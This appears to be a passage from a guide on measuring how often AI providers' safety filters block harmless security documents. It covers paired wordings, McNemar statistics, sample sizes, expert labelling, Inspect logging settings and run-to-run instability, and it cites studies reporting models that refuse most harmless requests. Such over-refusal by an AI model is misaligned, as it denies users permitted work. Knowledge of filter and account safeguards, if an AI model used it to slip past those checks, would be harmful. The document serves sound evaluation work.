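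The instruction sent with a document can affect the result more than the document itself. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) began harmless plain-text requests with a fixed introduction saying that the request was in an unusual format. Llama 3.1's refusal rate rose from 10% to 83%, while Qwen 2.5's rose from 11% to 12%. A tester should therefore use the same neutral instruction throughout, such as "Summarise this document in three sentences". Sending it with the power-cut report shows whether the instruction itself triggers the filter.

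Length can confound the test because neutral phrases tend to be longer than technical terms. In the prompts that Zhang and colleagues used, the harmful requests averaged 86 characters and the harmless ones 74. Picking the longer of a harmful and a harmless request would have identified the harmful one about 65% of the time. Keeping the rewrites within a few per cent of each other's length avoids this problem.

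All requests should come from accounts with the same approval and settings, because both affect the safeguards that OpenAI applies. Its extra checks can also depend on the account's recent activity, so a block on one document could make a block on the next more likely. Sending the documents and versions in random order keeps this effect from favouring one wording but doesn't remove it. A long run of errors suggests that OpenAI has restricted the account, and the tester should discard those results.

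The tester should record the exact model, software version and date, start a new session for each request, and send all versions of a document on the same day.

### An example with 100 documents

Suppose that on one route the filter blocks 14 of 100 documents only in the security wording, blocks 2 only in the neutral wording, and treats the other 84 the same in both. A McNemar test checks whether a split of 14 to 2 could easily be chance.

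The test ignores the 84 documents, because they don't favour either wording. If wording made no difference, each of the other 16 would be equally likely to fall on either side, like a coin toss. Sixteen tosses have 2¹⁶ = 65,536 equally likely outcomes. One of these has no heads, 16 have one and 120 have two, so 137 outcomes have at most two heads. Doubling the figure allows for equally lopsided splits in the other direction:

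p = 2 × 137 / 65,536 ≈ 0.004.

If wording had no effect, a split at least this uneven would occur in about 4 of every 1,000 such tests, so chance is a poor explanation.

This is the exact version of the test, and it is rather cautious. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, calculated its false alarm rate at the usual 5% limit in 9,595 scenarios with no real difference, and the average was only 2%. They recommend the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split (here 120/65,536) from the p-value. Its false alarm rate never exceeded 5% in their scenarios. In the example, it gives a p-value of about 0.002.

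The security wording raised the block rate by 12 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4.5 to 19.5 points. The p-value doesn't measure the size of this effect.

Using the same documents in both wordings makes the test more sensitive, because much of the variation between documents has nothing to do with wording and pairing removes it. Suppose 30 of the 84 documents had been blocked in both versions. The block rates would then be 44% and 32%, and a standard test that treated these as two unrelated groups of 100 documents would give a p of about 0.08.

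A second route might have a split of 9 to 3, which gives a p of about 0.15. To claim that the route changes the effect of the words, the tester has to compare the two wording gaps directly, rather than infer from the separate p-values that words matter on the first route and not on the second. The gaps are 12 points on the first route and 6 on the second. If the two results were independent, the 95% margin on the 6-point difference between them would be about 10 points.

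Testing four routes also makes it more likely that at least one will produce a low p-value by chance. A simple correction is to divide the 5% limit by four, which gives 0.0125, and the first result's p-value is still below that.

### How many documents

A McNemar test needs enough documents whose outcome changes between the two wordings. Even if every change is in the same direction, five changes give a p-value of 0.06 and six give 0.03. If a filter blocks very few documents in either wording, a set of 100 may produce too few changes for a clear answer.

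Fagerland and colleagues estimate that the mid-p test needs about 104 pairs on average for an 80% chance of detecting a 15-percentage-point difference, and about 43 pairs for a 25-point difference. They warn against planning a study from these averages because the number of pairs needed depends heavily on the underlying rates. For a smaller effect, such as a filter that blocks 7% of documents only in the security wording and 2% only in the neutral wording, the usual approximation gives a required sample of about 280 documents.

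Showing that a filter rarely blocks harmless documents takes a similar number of documents. If the true false-positive rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no blocks in 300 documents would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. That result would therefore be reasonable evidence that the rate is below 1%. In general, after n documents without a block, the upper limit on the rate is about 3/n. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug-safety specialists use this "rule of 3" to put an upper limit on the risk of a side effect that no one in a trial had.

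If the filter blocks one document, the tester needs about 475 documents to keep the limit below 1%, and if it blocks two, about 630. The calculation for the Fable 5 quiz used a stricter criterion, 2.5% instead of 5%, which would require about 370 documents even if the filter blocked none.

The documents also have to be a fair sample of the team's work. Three hundred pages from one textbook share a subject and a style, so a clean result on them shows little about how the filter will treat incident reports.

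### Why the test needs a harmful set

A filter test needs both harmful requests and harmless documents. A filter that blocks everything would get a perfect score on harmful requests alone, and one that blocks nothing would do equally well on harmless documents alone.

Zhang and colleagues found a case of the first problem. They sent four small open models 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching themes. In plain text, Llama 3.1 refused 92% of the harmful requests and 10% of the harmless ones. In a disguised format, it refused 99% of both. Qwen 2.5 refused 91% of the disguised harmful requests and 30% of the harmless ones. A benchmark of only harmful requests would rank Llama as slightly safer than Qwen, although Llama's refusals no longer depended on whether a request was harmful.

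They measure this with the harm gap:

harm gap = share of harmful items refused − share of harmless items refused.

Llama's gap fell from 82 points in plain text to zero in the disguised format, while Qwen's gap in the disguised format was 61 points. These gaps were based on refusals by models, but the same measure works for blocks by a filter.

The harmless set can also reveal improvements. Zhang and colleagues tested Tülu 3, another open model, at successive stages of its safety training. Between the first stage and the last, refusals of disguised harmful requests fell from 99% to 94%, a drop that could be due to chance. Refusals of harmless ones fell from 79% to 48%, so the harm gap rose from 20 to 46 points.

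The harmful and harmless test sets should cover the same subjects. A filter that blocked all text about security would score well on a test that compared attack requests with recipes. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by using JailbreakBench, a benchmark that pairs each harmful request with a harmless one on the same theme.

For the harmful set, a team should use an existing security benchmark whose owners control access, and should get the provider's permission first. The team doesn't need to write new attack requests. It also shouldn't reword the harmful items in neutral terms, because that would be searching for ways past the filter. The original wording is enough to measure how much the filter catches.

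The tester should send the harmful set from a separate authorised account. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, an organisation whose requests to GPT-5 repeatedly reach high risk thresholds receives errors and a warning email. If the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, it loses access to the model. On a shared account, those restrictions would spoil the harmless results too. But the two accounts might have slightly different safeguards, so the tester should run part of the harmless set on both before sending anything harmful.

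### Who decides that a document is harmless

At least three people who know security work should label the documents independently, before anyone has seen the filter's decisions. They should judge each document together with its task. A request to summarize a malware analysis is harmless, but a request to repair the malware it describes may not be.

Experts will disagree, as they did in about one in six pairs of ratings on the CyberDualEval tasks. The tester can publish the level of agreement and give separate block rates for unanimous and disputed items. Dropping the disputed items would make the filter look better than it is, and settling them by majority vote would hide the disagreement. Suppose a filter blocks 24 of 300 documents that a majority calls harmless, a rate of 8%. If it blocks 6 of the 240 unanimous ones (2.5%) and 18 of the 60 disputed ones (30%), most of the blocks are on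 documents that the experts found difficult.

Some blocks on harmless documents are intentional. For Anthropic's models, testers can also label each item with its category in Anthropic's published policy: prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use or benign. A block on a harmless item in a category that Anthropic means to restrict still hinders the user, so it belongs in the overall block rate, but it isn't evidence that the classifier misclassified the document. Separate rates for each category show users how often the filter blocks harmless documents and show developers how many of those blocks are unintended.

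Because of the safety margin, a tester can't tell a misreading from deliberate caution, even in the benign category. Under the policy, the cyber classifiers also don't cover fraud and social engineering without malware. If a filter blocks a guide to recognising scam emails, a different classifier may be responsible, so the log should include the category that the provider returns.

### Recording what happened

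The UK AI Security Institute's *Fallbacks* explains how Inspect, the institute's software for testing models, handles filter blocks. When Anthropic's API returns the stop reason "refusal", Inspect records "content_filter" and keeps the category, such as "cyber". For OpenAI's models, testers should watch for the error code "cyber_policy", though earlier requests may have caused the error.

A model refusal has no such marker, so a person or another model has to read the answer, and the instructions for judging it need care. Zhang and colleagues told their automatic judge to count a reply that only repeated the request as a refusal. Under that rule, a judge would mark every successful copy on the file-writing route as a refusal. Filter blocks and model refusals should have separate totals.

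Inspect's default settings suit general testing better than testing filters. Inspect normally gives a blocked task a score of zero, which looks the same as a failure to solve the task. The setting "fail_on_refusal" turns the block into an error, but by default the first error stops the whole evaluation, so the tester must also set Inspect to continue after errors. These settings can also apply to a model that grades the answers, since a filter might block that model when it reads the same security document.

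Automatic retries can hide blocks, so the tester should turn them off. One of Inspect's standard agents doesn't retry a blocked request by default, but another retries it three times. If each attempt had an independent 30% chance of being blocked, all four attempts would be blocked less than 1% of the time.

Fallback should be off too. With fallback on, Anthropic recognises a conversation by its content and may send later requests straight to the substitute model, so a repeat run of the same document could skip the filter under test. Inspect counts such a turn as a fallback even though no classifier declined it. The UK AI Security Institute's guide says the API doesn't report the category of the original refusal after a switch, but Anthropic's guide says a marker in the response contains it. With fallback off, the refusal itself contains the category.

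Since OpenAI has also rerouted suspicious Codex requests, the log should always include the name of the model that answered.

Testers should also read a sample of the logs. The UK AI Security Institute reviewed 6,390 transcripts for *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* and found quality problems that included refusals and faulty tool use. If a tool fails and the document never reaches the model, a careless tester would count the document as allowed by the filter.

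### Repeats, sessions and later changes

The same request can produce different results. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful prompts to four small open models 20 times each, with different random seeds and levels of randomness. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the prompts got inconsistent verdicts. For Llama 3.1, a single run agreed with the overall verdict 92.5% of the time. Some prompts changed verdict even with the models' randomness turned off, partly because the judge was inconsistent. When Zhang and colleagues repeated a run with randomness turned off, 1.0% to 4.3% of refusal verdicts changed.

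These figures are for model refusals, and a separate filter may be more consistent. Three runs of each request are a reasonable start, with more for documents that have mixed results. Before testing, the tester needs to set a rule for combining the runs, such as counting a document as blocked if two of its three runs were blocked.

Three runs of 100 documents are still evidence about only 100 documents, and several extracts from one report also belong in one group. In the test by Demirkiran and Ernstberger, translating one hotel request into Turkish raised an action classifier's block rate on 26 related actions from 12% to 92%. Treating those as 26 independent results would greatly overstate the evidence. Their confidence intervals are probably also too narrow, as they acknowledge, because all 1,220 actions came from just 58 user requests.

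False blocks tend to cluster, so their rate per document doesn't determine how many working sessions the filter interrupts. The tester should also run realistic sessions and count how many have at least one block. Documents after the first block in a session shouldn't count as separate tests, because the blocked text may still be in the context.

A result applies only to the filter as it was on the day of the test. Anthropic retrained Fable 5's biology classifier in August without changing the model's name. It announced that change, but a provider can also update a filter without notice. A team that depends on the model can rerun a fixed set of documents every month and compare the old and new results with the same McNemar test, with the two dates in place of the two wordings.

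Borderline documents are the most useful for detecting such changes. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) measured how often paraphrasing a text changed the labels of six safety classifiers. Fewer than 1% of labels changed for texts scored as confidently safe, compared with 24% to 83% for ambiguous texts. A small change in a filter's threshold should likewise affect borderline documents first.

If the team chooses a set of blocked documents from a single run, the set will usually do better on the next run even if the filter hasn't changed, because some of the documents were blocked by chance. To avoid mistaking this for an improvement, the team should choose the set from one group of runs and take its baseline from a fresh run.
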